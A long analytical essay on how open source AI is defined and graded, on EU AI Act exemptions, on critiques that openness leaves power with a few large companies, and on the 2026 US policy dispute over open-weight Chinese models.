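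Redistribution remains difficult even for people who want the data. In an OSI forum discussion titled *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI*, one participant proposed requiring training datasets but accepting material that anyone can obtain, such as Common Crawl, even without an open licence. Another replied that Debian still could not host such data, because the definition would not guarantee Debian the right to redistribute it.

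The position of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) is stronger on rebuilding a model than on studying one, because a model could meet its definition and still not allow research that needs the full training dataset. The two graduates who rebuilt GPT-2 from OpenAI's description of its data came close to what the OSI means by a substantially equivalent system, but they could not have used their dataset to find out whether OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on a particular page. The Olmo study of memorising and forgetting, which the OSI praised in September 2026, also depended on the full dataset.

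The OSI's remaining argument is that a data requirement would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. Several groups have since made that niche larger. The French company Pleias released a collection of more than two trillion tokens in November 2024, and its February 2026 version holds about 2.27 trillion tokens that Pleias describes as public domain or permissively licensed, according to *Open source in the AI age* (2026), a forum discussion among European open source specialists. Meta used about seven times as many for Llama 3.1. A developer can therefore train a useful model on open text, but on far less of it than the largest companies use.

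Critics also objected to how the OSI reached its decision. A forum participant accused Meta's employees of using the process to keep training data out of the requirements. Two Meta employees sat in the group that studied Llama 2, and for a time only that group could cast negative votes. The OSI says it later recounted without those votes and got the same result. Meta gained little in any case, since Llama 2 failed the test and Meta rejected the definition.

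### Where the definition stands in 2026

Version 1.0 is still the OSI's definition, and neither side has changed its position on the data. A year after publication, Perens told FOSS Force that the OSI had hoped to reduce openwashing but still named it as a problem in its own anniversary report. He added that most AI companies had not accepted the OSI's authority. Brock said the definition had encouraged others to write their own, and mentioned a Meta-sponsored report that did so. She prefers to define openness separately for software, data and models, and OpenUK now avoids the phrase "open source AI" where it can.

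The OSI has had more success with governments. On 29 May 2026 the G7's digital ministers approved a shared vocabulary for openness in AI, after working on it with the OSI for three months, according to the Open Source Initiative (2026). The top tier, "Open Source AI with Open Data", covers systems released under an open source licence with their weights, code and full training data. The next tier, "Open Source AI", lets a developer leave out data that it legally or technically cannot share, provided it gives information about what is missing. This is closer to the OSI's guidance than to the looser wording of its definition, because developers must release their data unless they have a reason to withhold it.

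The G7, however, chose a vocabulary with four tiers over the OSI's yes-or-no approach. Its ministers wrote that the meaning of open source AI "remains contested", which the analyst firm RedMonk reads as an implicit rejection of existing definitions. The G7 encourages but does not require its members to use the vocabulary.

Many people who run open models at home care less about these definitions. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), which examined discussions on the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, found that users judged openness mainly by what they could do with the released files, especially the weights. This helps explain why a model such as Llama could be popular with developers while failing every formal test. The finding does not answer the OSI's concern about what a label leads people to expect.

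### Grading openness part by part

Other researchers think that a yes-or-no label is the wrong tool for AI. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, graded 40 text generators and six image generators whose makers described them as open. They looked at 14 features in three groups:

- what the developer makes available, such as code, data and weights;
- how well it documents the system, for example in papers, model cards and data sheets;
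- how people get access to it, including the licence.

The assessment scored each feature as open (1 point), partly open (0.5) or closed (0), and linked every judgement to public evidence. It also graded ChatGPT and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E as closed models for comparison.

Olmo, BLOOMZ (a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions) and AmberChat ranked as the most open. Roughly the bottom third of the text generators came with weights and little else, and some were barely more open than ChatGPT. Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere all ranked low. Among the image generators, only Stable Diffusion was open enough for outsiders to examine its training data, and those who did found legal problems and disturbing images. The survey makes it possible to count cases of openwashing rather than just allege them, although the count covers only systems that Liesenfeld and Dingemanse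 found and chose to include.

They compare BLOOMZ and Llama 2 in detail. The BLOOMZ team released its training code and documented its data at length. Meta released only scripts for running Llama 2 and described the data as "a new mix" from public sources. It also withheld more than a million human comparisons of answers that it had used to improve the model. BLOOMZ's licence requires users to disclose when a text is machine-generated, while Llama 2's only forbids them from claiming that a human wrote it.

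Liesenfeld and Dingemanse fear that a simple test would be easy to game. If the licence alone decided whether a model was open source, a developer could put an open licence on the weights, which are the hardest part to understand, and gain the benefits of being open source. They compare this with the fair trade coffee movement, which began by helping farmers. They argue that large companies later diluted its standards. In the OSI forum discussion *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a post drawing on their paper warned that a single definition gives corporate lobbyists a "single pressure point".

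The OSI's definition avoids the crudest version of this problem because it also requires code and information about the data. But grading also has a weakness, since the result depends on how the grader weighs the parts. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse gave all 14 features equal weight, so a peer-reviewed paper counts as much as the training data, though they suggest that others might weight the data more heavily. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* gives a closed model with an ordinary API two of the three points for access to weights. People who see only the total could think such a model is fairly open.

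Liesenfeld and Dingemanse put BLOOM's instruction-following version near the top because the team shared and documented so much, but BLOOM's licence kept it from passing the OSI's test. Someone who saw only one of these results could miss either the limits on how some people may use the model or the years of careful documentation behind it.

Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) turned their survey into the European Open Source AI Index (OSAI Index), which grades models on 15 features and lets people compare them side by side. Its list of 27 August 2026 has more than 120 entries and appears to run from most to least open. The top four are YuLan-Mini from China, Apertus from Switzerland, BLOOMZ and Olmo. OpenAI's gpt-oss is about halfway down, Llama 4 is in the bottom third, and Lumo, an assistant from the privacy company Proton, is last. One company's releases can also rank far apart in the OSAI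 Index. Meta's speech recognition system Omnilingual ASR is 16th, far above any Llama model that Meta released.

The Model Openness Framework of White and colleagues combines grades with fixed conditions. It sorts its 17 components into three classes, each including everything in the class below. The lowest class covers the weights, the architecture and basic documentation. The middle class adds the code for training, running and testing the model, and the highest adds the datasets and a research paper. Every component required for a class must have a suitable open licence. A developer can therefore make a limited claim to openness, and there is still a clear test of whether that claim is true.

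Two other approaches don't use a total score. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Unbundling AI Openness*, treat data, model files, code, documentation, metadata and infrastructure as separate scales, so that a lawmaker worried about accountability, for example, could ask for openness in the parts that serve it. Paris and colleagues sorted concepts of openness into a taxonomy instead of grading models. They collected 98 concepts from many fields using topic modelling, which finds recurring themes in a large body of text. They argue that software has shaped the debate too much, and that a list of permitted actions leaves out other things people want from openness, such as certain properties of the system and ethical aims.

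### Sixteen well-known releases

In August 2026, Mozilla compared sixteen open releases that it judged "notable", marking what each one provided as yes, partial or no. None came with the data recipe that the OSI asks for, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

The finding applies only to those sixteen releases. Elsewhere in the report, Mozilla's chief technology officer praises a Swiss national model whose makers released the weights, data and training code. Every entry in the table lacks the data recipe, so neither that model nor Olmo can be among them, and Mozilla seems to have picked releases for their prominence. The table is good evidence that the best-known open models fall short of the OSI's definition, but it is a poor guide to how many models meet it.

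Mozilla also confused the two OSI definitions, even though it endorsed the one for AI in 2024. The ten points it printed as "the OSI definition" come from the one for software, which covers source code and licences but does not mention training data.

### What the label is worth under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models, which include most foundation models. Articles 53 and 54 exempt providers of free and open-source models from three of these duties: preparing technical documentation for the EU's AI Office, preparing an information pack for companies that build the model into their own products, and, for providers based outside the EU, appointing a representative there. They must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.

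The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those powerful enough to cause harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk when a developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, so no change of licence could have made it exempt while that presumption stood.

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a provider loses the exemption if it charges for the model, limits it to research or non-commercial use, bans redistribution, restricts use above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular purposes. The provider may still require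 credit, require the same licence for modified versions, and set proportionate limits on dangerous uses.

This test is close to the OSI's on licences but much looser on what a developer has to release, since it does not require training code or any information about the training data beyond the public summary. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with its Apache 2.0 licence, could therefore count as open source in EU law while failing the OSI's definition. Maris objects to restrictive licences for a different reason. Lawmakers granted the exemption because they expected open models to help research and growth, and a model that some companies are not allowed to use contributes less to both.

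Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warned in 2024, when the Act was still a draft, that the exemption would reward openwashing. Companies have less to gain from openwashing under the final rules than they feared, because every provider must publish the training summary. Open source providers can skip two documents meant for regulators and business customers, so those groups would lose most if a company wrongly called its model open source.

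Llama 2, with its user limit and banned uses, makes a good test case.

| Test | Result for Llama 2 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The OSI's software definition | Fails | The licence excludes the largest companies and bans certain uses |
| The OSI's AI definition | Fails | The same licence terms; no training code; only a vague description of the data |
| Model Openness Framework | Does not reach the lowest class | The weights do not have an open licence |
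| Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's grading | Low | Meta released the weights but little else |
| EU exemption | Does not qualify | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need a separate licence |

The user limit alone disqualifies Llama 2 under both OSI definitions and the Commission's guidelines. If Meta had removed the limit but kept some of the safety bans, EU law might have treated the model as open source. The OSI would still have rejected it, because its definition does not let a license ban any uses and because Meta withheld the training code.

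## The case that openness leaves power with a few companies

A developer can pass the strictest of these tests and publish its weights, code and training data in full, as Ai2 does with Olmo. Widder, Whittaker and West argue that a few large companies would still hold most of the power over AI. Building a large system and running it for the public also takes data centres, specialised chips and thousands of hours of human work, which published files don't provide.

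Their working paper, *Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023), includes a history of OpenAI, an account of lobbying over the EU's AI Act and replies to common arguments about openness. The *Nature* version, *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2024), leaves these out and shortens the business history but adds newer figures on the chip market and names specific remedies.

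The working paper ends by warning that relying on open source AI alone "could make things far worse". That warning also changed in Nature, where Widder, Whittaker and West say that openness alone "does not perturb the concentration of power" and direct their harsher criticism at how companies talk about openness.

### One word, two traditions

According to the working paper, part of the problem is that "open" mixes ideas from open source software and open science. Open source covers what users may do with a program, while open science means publishing methods and data so that other researchers can check a result. An AI company that does a little of either can get credit for both.

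In 2023 people used "open" for anything from a fully documented model to little more than an API. They called both GPT-Neo and Llama 2 open, for example. The non-profit EleutherAI released GPT-Neo under the MIT licence and trained it on the Pile, a public dataset it had assembled from 22 smaller ones, including Wikipedia and YouTube subtitles. Llama 2 came without an open licence or its training data.

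People also associate the word with old hopes about software, such as that many readers will catch a program's faults and that small developers can compete with large ones. In 2023, Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Jim Waldo, a computer scientist, applied these hopes to large language models (LLMs), announcing "an era of LLM democratization". Widder and colleagues reply that open source software fulfilled these hopes to varying degrees, but that large AI systems need resources that software never did.

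The working paper applies "open" to all these offerings, including those it describes as openwashing, because lawmakers hear the weak claims to openness along with the strong ones. A better definition would not answer its argument. But what Meta gained from Llama is weak evidence about GPT-Neo or Olmo, and the paper often moves between the two kinds of release.

### What openness offers, and its limits

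Widder and colleagues think openness can offer transparency, reusability and extensibility, and they find a limit in each.

Transparency means that outsiders can read and check a system's code, documentation and data, which makes some audits possible. But while programmers can often work out what ordinary software will do by reading it, nobody can tell from a model's code and documentation how it will behave in a particular hospital or school. Outsiders have to test it there, which takes money and cooperation.

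Code that anyone can read may still go unchecked. OpenSSL, an open source program that encrypts web traffic, protected two-thirds of the world's websites while the project received about $2,000 a year in donations. It contained a fault, called Heartbleed, that could let attackers steal passwords and other private information. After the fault became public in 2014, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other companies set up a fund for projects like OpenSSL and gave $300,000 each. The working paper concludes that anyone who promises safety through openness should explain who will do the auditing and who is responsible for fixing the faults.

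Heartbleed is good evidence that letting people audit code does not mean they will. It is weaker evidence against openness itself, because the remedy was to pay people to read the code, and outsiders can do that only if they have access to it.

Reusability means that others have the files and the legal right to use them. It is limited mainly by the cost of running a model for many users. Stanford researchers built Alpaca, a language model small enough to run on a laptop, but soon took down their public chatbot because of its cost and its false answers. The working paper also cites outside estimates that running ChatGPT for a week took more computing than training GPT-4, and that Microsoft would need $4 billion of equipment to put ChatGPT into its search engine, Bing. These figures are rough because companies keep the real ones secret.

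Running a model has since become much cheaper. The Open Source Initiative reports that the cost for open models fell by a factor of six to fifty in three years. A small firm can now do more with a downloaded model than it could in 2023, but serving millions of people still takes a lot of hardware.

Extensibility means building on a finished model, usually by fine-tuning it. This gives others limited control, because whoever trained the model from scratch has already made the most important choices, such as which text to train it on. Widder and colleagues describe most fine-tuned products as "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". The original developer can also benefit from other people's work. After Meta's first LLaMA model leaked, a Google engineer wrote in a leaked memo that Meta had "effectively garnered an entire planet's worth of free labor", because it could put outside improvements into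 its own products.

### What AI is made from

The two papers divide AI into five materials and ask which of them a developer can open.

| Material | What a developer can open | What a few companies still control |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Weights, architecture and training code | The means to train a large model from scratch |
| Data | The datasets, or a description of them | Private data, and the money to clean and combine large collections |
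| Labour | Workers' instructions, conditions and recorded judgements | The hiring of thousands of workers |
| Development frameworks | All of the code | The direction of the main projects |
| Compute | Some of the software that runs on the chips | The chips and data centres |

The amount of training data was one reason to doubt that outsiders could keep up. By the working paper's count, the developers of the largest open models in 2023 had used about one trillion tokens, compared with a reported 3.6 trillion for Google's PaLM 2. Meta closed that gap within a year with Llama 3.1. Meta is one of the world's richest companies, so this fits the argument that few companies can afford to train a model from scratch. DeepSeek fits less well, because it was a start-up outside the small group of American companies that the two papers describe.

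**Data.** Anyone can download Common Crawl or the Pile, but developers need to do more work on the data to train a good model. The BigScience project combined 498 datasets to train BLOOM, agreed on rules for governing them, and had people filter out spam and other unwanted text by hand. Free data can also depend on a large company's help. Amazon hosts Common Crawl under a sponsorship programme.

Open data can also harm the people it comes from. The Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media keeps its recordings under a licence based on guardianship, because many Māori lack the resources to benefit from open source technology. If it published its data, it wrote, Māori would "allow ourselves to be colonised digitally in the modern world". Mozilla's 2026 report on open source AI opens with the same broadcaster as an example of people who own their technology. The community gained power by building its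 own models and restricting access to its data, so local control does not always come with complete openness.

AI developers rely on people to label training data, compare a model's answers and filter out violent or hateful material. OpenAI hired workers in Kenya through the outsourcing firm Sama to read disturbing text for low wages. Google used staff from Accenture and Appen for its chatbot Bard, reportedly with little training and under tight deadlines. Companies publish little about this work, and most of what outsiders know comes from journalists and the workers. Widder and colleagues point out that hardly anyone calls a model closed because its developer withholds this information. None of the definitions and grading schemes in the previous section requires a developer to say what it paid its data workers.

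**Development frameworks** are collections of ready-made code for building and training models. The two most important, PyTorch from Meta and TensorFlow from Google, are open source, and anyone can copy them. Meta and Google still influence what goes into them by paying the developers. In 2023 the Linux Foundation formally housed PyTorch, but three of the project's four lead contributors worked for Meta and the fourth had previously worked there. Google made TensorFlow work especially well with its own AI chips, which it rents out through its cloud business.

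The evidence for concentration is strongest in compute. In Nature, Widder and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for leading AI chips at 70–90%, as of 2024. Developers usually program these chips with CUDA, Nvidia software that works only on Nvidia's hardware and had about four million developers. A rival that makes an equally fast chip therefore also has to persuade developers to rewrite or adapt their programs. OpenAI published Triton, an open source alternative to CUDA, but in 2023 it too worked only on Nvidia's chips.

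Independent projects often rely on a large company's generosity. Connor Leahy, a student who rebuilt GPT-2 in 2019, used computing that Google provided and joked that he owed the company "my firstborn child". BigScience is a partial exception. It trained BLOOM on the French state's Jean Zay supercomputer, but the model then ran on Amazon's cloud. Widder and colleagues say such use of state-owned computers is rare, since most public computing schemes rent from the same few companies.

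### Four companies that gained from open source

The working paper also draws on the history of software to show how companies can benefit from giving things away.

IBM invested $1 billion in Linux (in 1999, according to the paper), largely to weaken Microsoft. A business report from the time described the investment as an attempt to take customers from Windows and commercial versions of Unix, an older operating system.

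Google bought the phone operating system Android in 2005 and released it as open source in 2007. Developers wrote apps for it, the apps attracted buyers, and Android became the main alternative to Apple's system. In 2022 the UK's competition authority concluded that Google and Apple effectively shared the market. The open licence had encouraged competition among apps but had not made it easier to start a rival operating system. The European Commission also fined Google more than $4 billion over its conduct with Android.

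In 2018 the company behind MongoDB, a popular open source database, tightened its licence in response to cloud providers, which its head accused of "capturing all the value" and returning nothing to the community. In 2019 Amazon launched DocumentDB, its own version of the database, and sold it as a cloud service. Meta's terms for companies that host Muse Spark Open guard against a similar problem.

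Zuckerberg told investors in 2023 that the PyTorch framework had become an industry standard and that this was valuable because PyTorch was "integrated with our technology stack". When a university researcher builds something useful in PyTorch, Meta can add it to its products with little work, and often without having paid for it.

All four companies gained, but the cases differ in who lost. The Amazon and MongoDB case comes closest to what critics of open AI fear, since a giant profited from a smaller company's work. IBM's investment is evidence against that fear, because it weakened the dominant software company of the day and left everyone else with a better operating system. PyTorch helps Meta, but OpenAI has used it to build the GPT models that compete with Meta's. These examples show that openness can be a sound business strategy for a large company, but not that it usually makes an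 industry more concentrated.

### Lobbying in the name of openness

Widder and colleagues wrote the working paper in response to an apparent contradiction. While the EU was drafting its AI Act, the largest technology companies were among those pressing lawmakers hardest to exempt open source AI. They would have had little reason to do this if open AI threatened them.

LAION, a German non-profit that publishes AI datasets, led the campaign for an exemption with an open letter. Hugging Face and Stability AI, two companies whose business depends on open models, supported the campaign. Google warned of "a chilling effect on open collaboration in the AI ecosystem". A trade group representing IBM, Cisco and Oracle also argued for an exemption, as did the head of GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site.

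The proposed Act would have required developers of some systems to assess risks and document how the systems worked. LAION's letter argued that open models are safer because outsiders can examine them. The working paper calls this argument puzzling, because auditors would need much the same documents and tests as the Act would have required. It also discusses computer scientist Zeerak Talat's warning that an exemption could hurt small firms. If the company that trains a large open model has no duties under the Act, a start-up that fine-tunes the model may have to do all the compliance work.

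OpenAI took a different position in May 2023. It opposed burdensome licences or audits for existing models, open or closed, but wanted such controls for far more capable ones. Widder and colleagues read this as a way to protect a leading company from later challengers. They note that Microsoft had ties to both OpenAI and GitHub and could benefit whichever argument won.

This account of the companies' interests is plausible but hard to test. If lobbying for openness and lobbying against it both count as attempts to entrench power, no position a large company takes could be evidence against this account. The companies also got less than a full exemption, since the final Act's relief for open source does little for their largest models.

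Large companies argued for openness again in July 2026, when the US government was considering limits on open-weight models. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft guided a letter defending these models, signed by Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. Days later, employees of frontier developers published a letter asking for government help to slow AI development. *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) argues that both letters suit the same companies, since the first would spread AI through the economy and the second could give AI companies a large part in writing the rules.

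### The argument in steps

The argument as a whole runs roughly like this:

1. To build a large AI system and offer it widely, a company needs models, data, labour, frameworks and compute.
2. A developer can publish models, data and code for others to copy, but it cannot publish a workforce or a data centre.
3. A few companies control most of the computing power and can best afford the labour, and some of them also steer the main frameworks.
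4. People who build on open models therefore still depend on those companies.
5. Those companies also profit from what outsiders build, and they use the language of openness to ask for lighter regulation.

Steps 1 to 4 support the modest claim that openness alone will not spread power over AI. With step 5, they support the stronger claim that openness can concentrate power further without other checks on these companies.

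The modest claim that openness leaves power with a few companies is well supported. Data centres cannot be copied as open models can. Open models account for 20% of use but only 4% of revenue, according to the Open Source Initiative. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers handle about 88% of American companies' API use. Its author works for Reflection, a company that favours open weights.

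How much the claim matters depends on what one means by power. A clinic that runs Muse Glimmer on its own computer gains real independence in its daily work, because it needs nobody's permission to keep using the model and Meta cannot raise the price or withdraw it. But the clinic still cannot decide what Meta trains next or whether Meta will release it. Widder and colleagues care mostly about who controls those decisions, while many supporters of open models care more about the independence of users.

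The stronger claim has less support. Establishing it would require comparing today's industry with one in which nobody released any weights, and business precedents don't provide that comparison. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) also offers some evidence against it, finding that downloads of open models had shifted away from Google, Meta and OpenAI towards independent developers and Chinese companies. Downloads don't measure revenue, but if large American companies had taken control of open models as thoroughly as the precedents suggest, their share of downloads would probably have held up.

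The version in Nature is easier to defend because its criticism is of the rhetoric. A company can use the word "open" to win an undeserved exemption even if its released models do some good.

In the working paper, Widder and colleagues also respond to the view that open models protect against concentration. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had argued that requiring a government licence to offer AI would leave everyone using similar models with similar faults. Widder and colleagues reply that this has already happened, since many open products are built from a handful of large models. A flaw in one widely copied open model could spread just as a flaw in a popular closed one does. This is a fair point about fine-tuned copies, although anyone with the weights can at least look for the flaw and try to fix their own copy.

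On misuse, they accept that bad actors can fine-tune open models, but ask why renting a similarly powerful model from Microsoft or Google should be less dangerous. One answer is that a company can cut off a customer it catches misusing its model. They also argue that a market of a few large rivals has its own dangers, because competition pushes companies to release products before testing them properly.

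### Replies from supporters of openness

The most useful published reply came from Open Future, a European think tank that works on digital commons. In *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open* (2023), Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller accept the diagnosis and quote a review by Luis Villa, who wrote that openness "is not a magic bullet to the heart of power". They had made a similar point since 2020, using the name "the paradox of open" for the idea that openness "can both challenge and enable the concentration of power". But they draw a different conclusion from it. They argue that any alternative to the large companies' AI must still be open, and that public bodies should supply what openness cannot.

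They want the EU to pay for computing centres that open source researchers can use. They write that researchers without corporate help often cannot afford the "freedom to run the code". LAION had already petitioned for a publicly funded research centre able to build large models, and President Macron had announced money for French "digital commons" in AI.

They propose a data commons, a shared collection with rules about who may use it and what users must give back. A company that trains on it might have to contribute data or help maintain it. This would address Te Hiku Media's worry better than plain open data would.

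Widder and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They wrote that the fullest kind of openness is necessary but not sufficient for any level playing field in AI, and that they were taking no position on whether openness is good or bad in general. They were less hopeful than Open Future, since more than one of them doubted that AI could ever be democratic. The two sides later discussed the paper on a call. According to Open Future's account of the call, *AI and the Commons* (2024), the participants agreed that openness no longer works as a general cure, and Open Future repeated that openness was "worth preserving".

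The working paper warned that public computing schemes usually end up renting from the companies whose power they are meant to offset. But Mozilla reports that a public consortium has since trained the Swiss national model on public supercomputers. So a government can pay for a complete open model without renting a large company's cloud, though it is less clear whether it can keep pace with the frontier this way.

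Mia Lykou Lund, an intern at the OSI, was more critical. In *Preserving Open Values in artificial intelligence*, she argues that the working paper undervalues transparency and blames openness for problems that come from corporate wealth. She writes that open source never promised democracy and needs political measures alongside it. She also asks what standard people would use to judge AI systems if they gave up on openness.

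Her point about wealth is close to the paper's own view that openness cannot fix a problem of money and infrastructure. Her question is a better challenge, because the working paper has far more on how companies misuse openness than on what a regulator or buyer should look for instead of openness.

Others have built on the argument without sharing its pessimism. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) observes that people need compute, further training and oversight before a downloaded model is useful, and calls for public institutions to provide them. The AI Now Institute, which West helps to lead, published an essay in October 2024 that cites the working paper but presents "meaningful openness" as a way to challenge concentrated power. So even people close to the paper did not read it as a case for closed models.

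### From making AI to selling it

The AI Now Institute has since extended the case from the materials needed to build AI to the ways companies sell it. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Inflection AI all looked like possible challengers to the established companies in 2023. Two years later, only OpenAI and Anthropic were still among the leaders, and both had backing from large cloud companies.

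These partnerships tie AI developers financially to the companies that rent them computers. According to the AI Now Institute, Microsoft was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue in 2025, up to a total of $92 billion, and OpenAI spent more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's services. Newer cloud companies were not fully independent either. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and presented itself as an alternative, depended on Microsoft and similar companies for almost all its business.

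DeepSeek seemed to threaten this arrangement in January 2025, when it released a strong, downloadable model made with much less computing power. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17% in a day, but Amazon's, Meta's and Apple's rose, and the AI Now Institute thinks investors had good reason to favour them. A company that owns data centres or popular products can use a cheap model as easily as anyone else. Google can add AI to its search engine, Microsoft to its office software and Apple to its phones, where each already has millions of customers, while a start-up with an equally good model still has to find users.

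The report adds that lower prices may increase total demand for computing, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. If running a model costs half as much but people use it four times as often, cloud companies rent out twice as much computing. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon expected demand to grow, and planned to spend about $300 billion on data centres and related equipment in 2025. Large technology companies had spent more than $180 billion the year before.

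This part of the case explains why an open model can succeed and still leave cloud companies stronger. It is less convincing about the AI industry as a whole. In the report, the large companies win whether computing stays scarce or becomes cheap, so few outcomes could prove it wrong. It also treats companies with different interests as one group. A free model that anyone can host helps Amazon, which rents out the computers, but it takes customers from companies such as OpenAI that mainly sell access to their own models.

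In 2026 the AI Now Institute took the argument into local politics. Its *Press* page describes the People's AI Assembly, which it held in New York on 19 October with the media group More Perfect Union. Mayor Zohran Mamdani spoke there about the expansion of data centres and backed a wider pause on building them in New York. In an interview that month, Amba Kak, who leads the institute with West, discussed the public's part in a "slow bailout" of AI companies.

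### Antitrust and privacy law

In Nature, Widder and colleagues propose that governments pursue antitrust enforcement and data privacy protections alongside openness. Otherwise, they argue, the largest companies will keep deciding what outsiders may see and controlling the infrastructure that outsiders need.

Antitrust law could stop a company from using its control of one market to win another, for example by making its own model the default for people who already use its search engine or cloud. Privacy law could limit how much personal information a company may collect through its products and reuse to train AI. This would reduce the company's advantage over open developers, few of which have billions of users.

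The AI Now Institute welcomed the government's cases against Google and Meta in 2025, but American courts have given this approach mixed support. A federal court ruled in 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, while another federal judge rejected the case against Meta in November 2025. Hard Reset, introducing an interview with West, argued that the Trump administration was helping a few companies through federal contracts and deals over land for data centres. It also noted that the administration had removed blog posts by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, and that many of these posts had supported open source AI.

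Both legal remedies would restrain companies that already have power, but they would do little for the Kenyan data workers whose conditions the working paper describes. They also would not help small developers pay for the computing needed to train models, so Open Future's proposal for public computing centres complements the legal remedies.

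## The case that downloadable models spread power

Supporters of downloadable models think releasing weights already takes some power away from large AI companies, because whoever has the weights can decide what the model does and where it runs. Antitrust and privacy law would instead restrain those companies from outside.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this argument in a 2024 academic paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The two lead authors worked at Princeton and Stanford. Their 23 co-authors included employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which all had a business interest in open models.

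### Who decides how a model behaves

A company that runs a closed model decides alone which requests the model will refuse. Kapoor and colleagues compare this with the power of social media platforms, since people increasingly get information through AI models. They write that closed models "implicitly impose a monolithic view" of acceptable behaviour. Developers who build on an open-weight model can fine-tune it to set different limits. For example, one group of researchers wanted to simulate how people behave online, including how they abuse one another, but most closed models would have suppressed the abusive messages.

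Hobbyists give similar reasons. *Open AI in the Wild* describes people who use "uncensored" versions of open models to write horror stories, and one person who used a model in therapy and ran it locally to protect patients' privacy.

This power goes mainly to people who can modify a model. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*, argues that the free software movement set out to free computer users but ended up freeing developers, and that supporters of open weights must decide whom they want to free. Someone who uses a chatbot built on an open model is still subject to the limits its maker chose, though they have more makers to choose from.

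In a broader argument about the balance of power, Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay starts from a hypothetical in which only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person could win in court even when they were in the wrong, he argues, but if everyone had such a lawyer, trials would be fairer than they are today. He applies the same reasoning to businesses, governments and AI itself, and concludes that "there is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence". He thinks the most dangerous course would be for leading developers to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

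The comparison with lawyers works only if everyone's lawyer is about equally good. Elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg says people will be able to buy more computing power through an auction, so a rich litigant's AI could spend much longer on a case than a poor one's. He also treats access to AI as if it were control over it. Much of what he promises is a free personal agent that Meta would supply, and its users would not control the model behind it. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* objects that "access is not power."

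### The dispute of July 2026

The argument became urgent after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and came third on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher.

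American officials had considered acting against Chinese open models the year before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four proposals from 2025:

- adding several Chinese developers to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access to their models without a licence;
- issuing a security advisory to discourage companies from using Chinese models;
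- letting American companies host these models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches;
- using the government's powers over supply chains against Chinese open models.

Officials who wanted to keep regulation from slowing innovation blocked all four. In *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, Stan (2026) reported in June 2026 that an interagency panel had approved many additions to the Entity List, including DeepSeek. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

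Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived the idea of restrictions. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting, describes weeks of debate among the White House chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries. Their options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. White House science chief Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable.

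OpenAI and Anthropic cited national security when they pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, according to the same report. Both companies sell access to closed models and were planning to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". OpenAI told the New York Times that open and closed models both have a role and that the progress of Chinese open models was a reason for a national framework.

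Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, became the best-known opponent of a ban. On 24 July he defended open models in his first post on X. He also told Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used", according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

*Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (Gibson, 2026) reprinted the letter that Microsoft guided in defence of open weights. Its signatories argued that open weights let hospitals, universities and start-ups use advanced AI without training a model or paying the highest prices for every task. They said customers could also keep control of their data and avoid being "locked into a single provider". They accepted that nobody can recall released weights, but thought defenders against cyberattacks needed models as capable as the attackers'.

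All the main backers had something to gain.

| Backer | Commercial interest in open weights |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and would depend less on a few large buyers if more companies ran their own |
| AMD | Sells competing AI chips |
| Microsoft | Can rent out computers for models it did not pay to train, although it has also invested in OpenAI |
| Amazon | Rents out computers in the same way, and has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic |
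| Meta | Trails the leading closed developers, and wants looser rules on distillation and training data |
| IBM | Publishes its own open models, called Granite, and sells services to businesses |
| Palantir | Sells software that can run on other companies' models, so cheaper models lower its costs |

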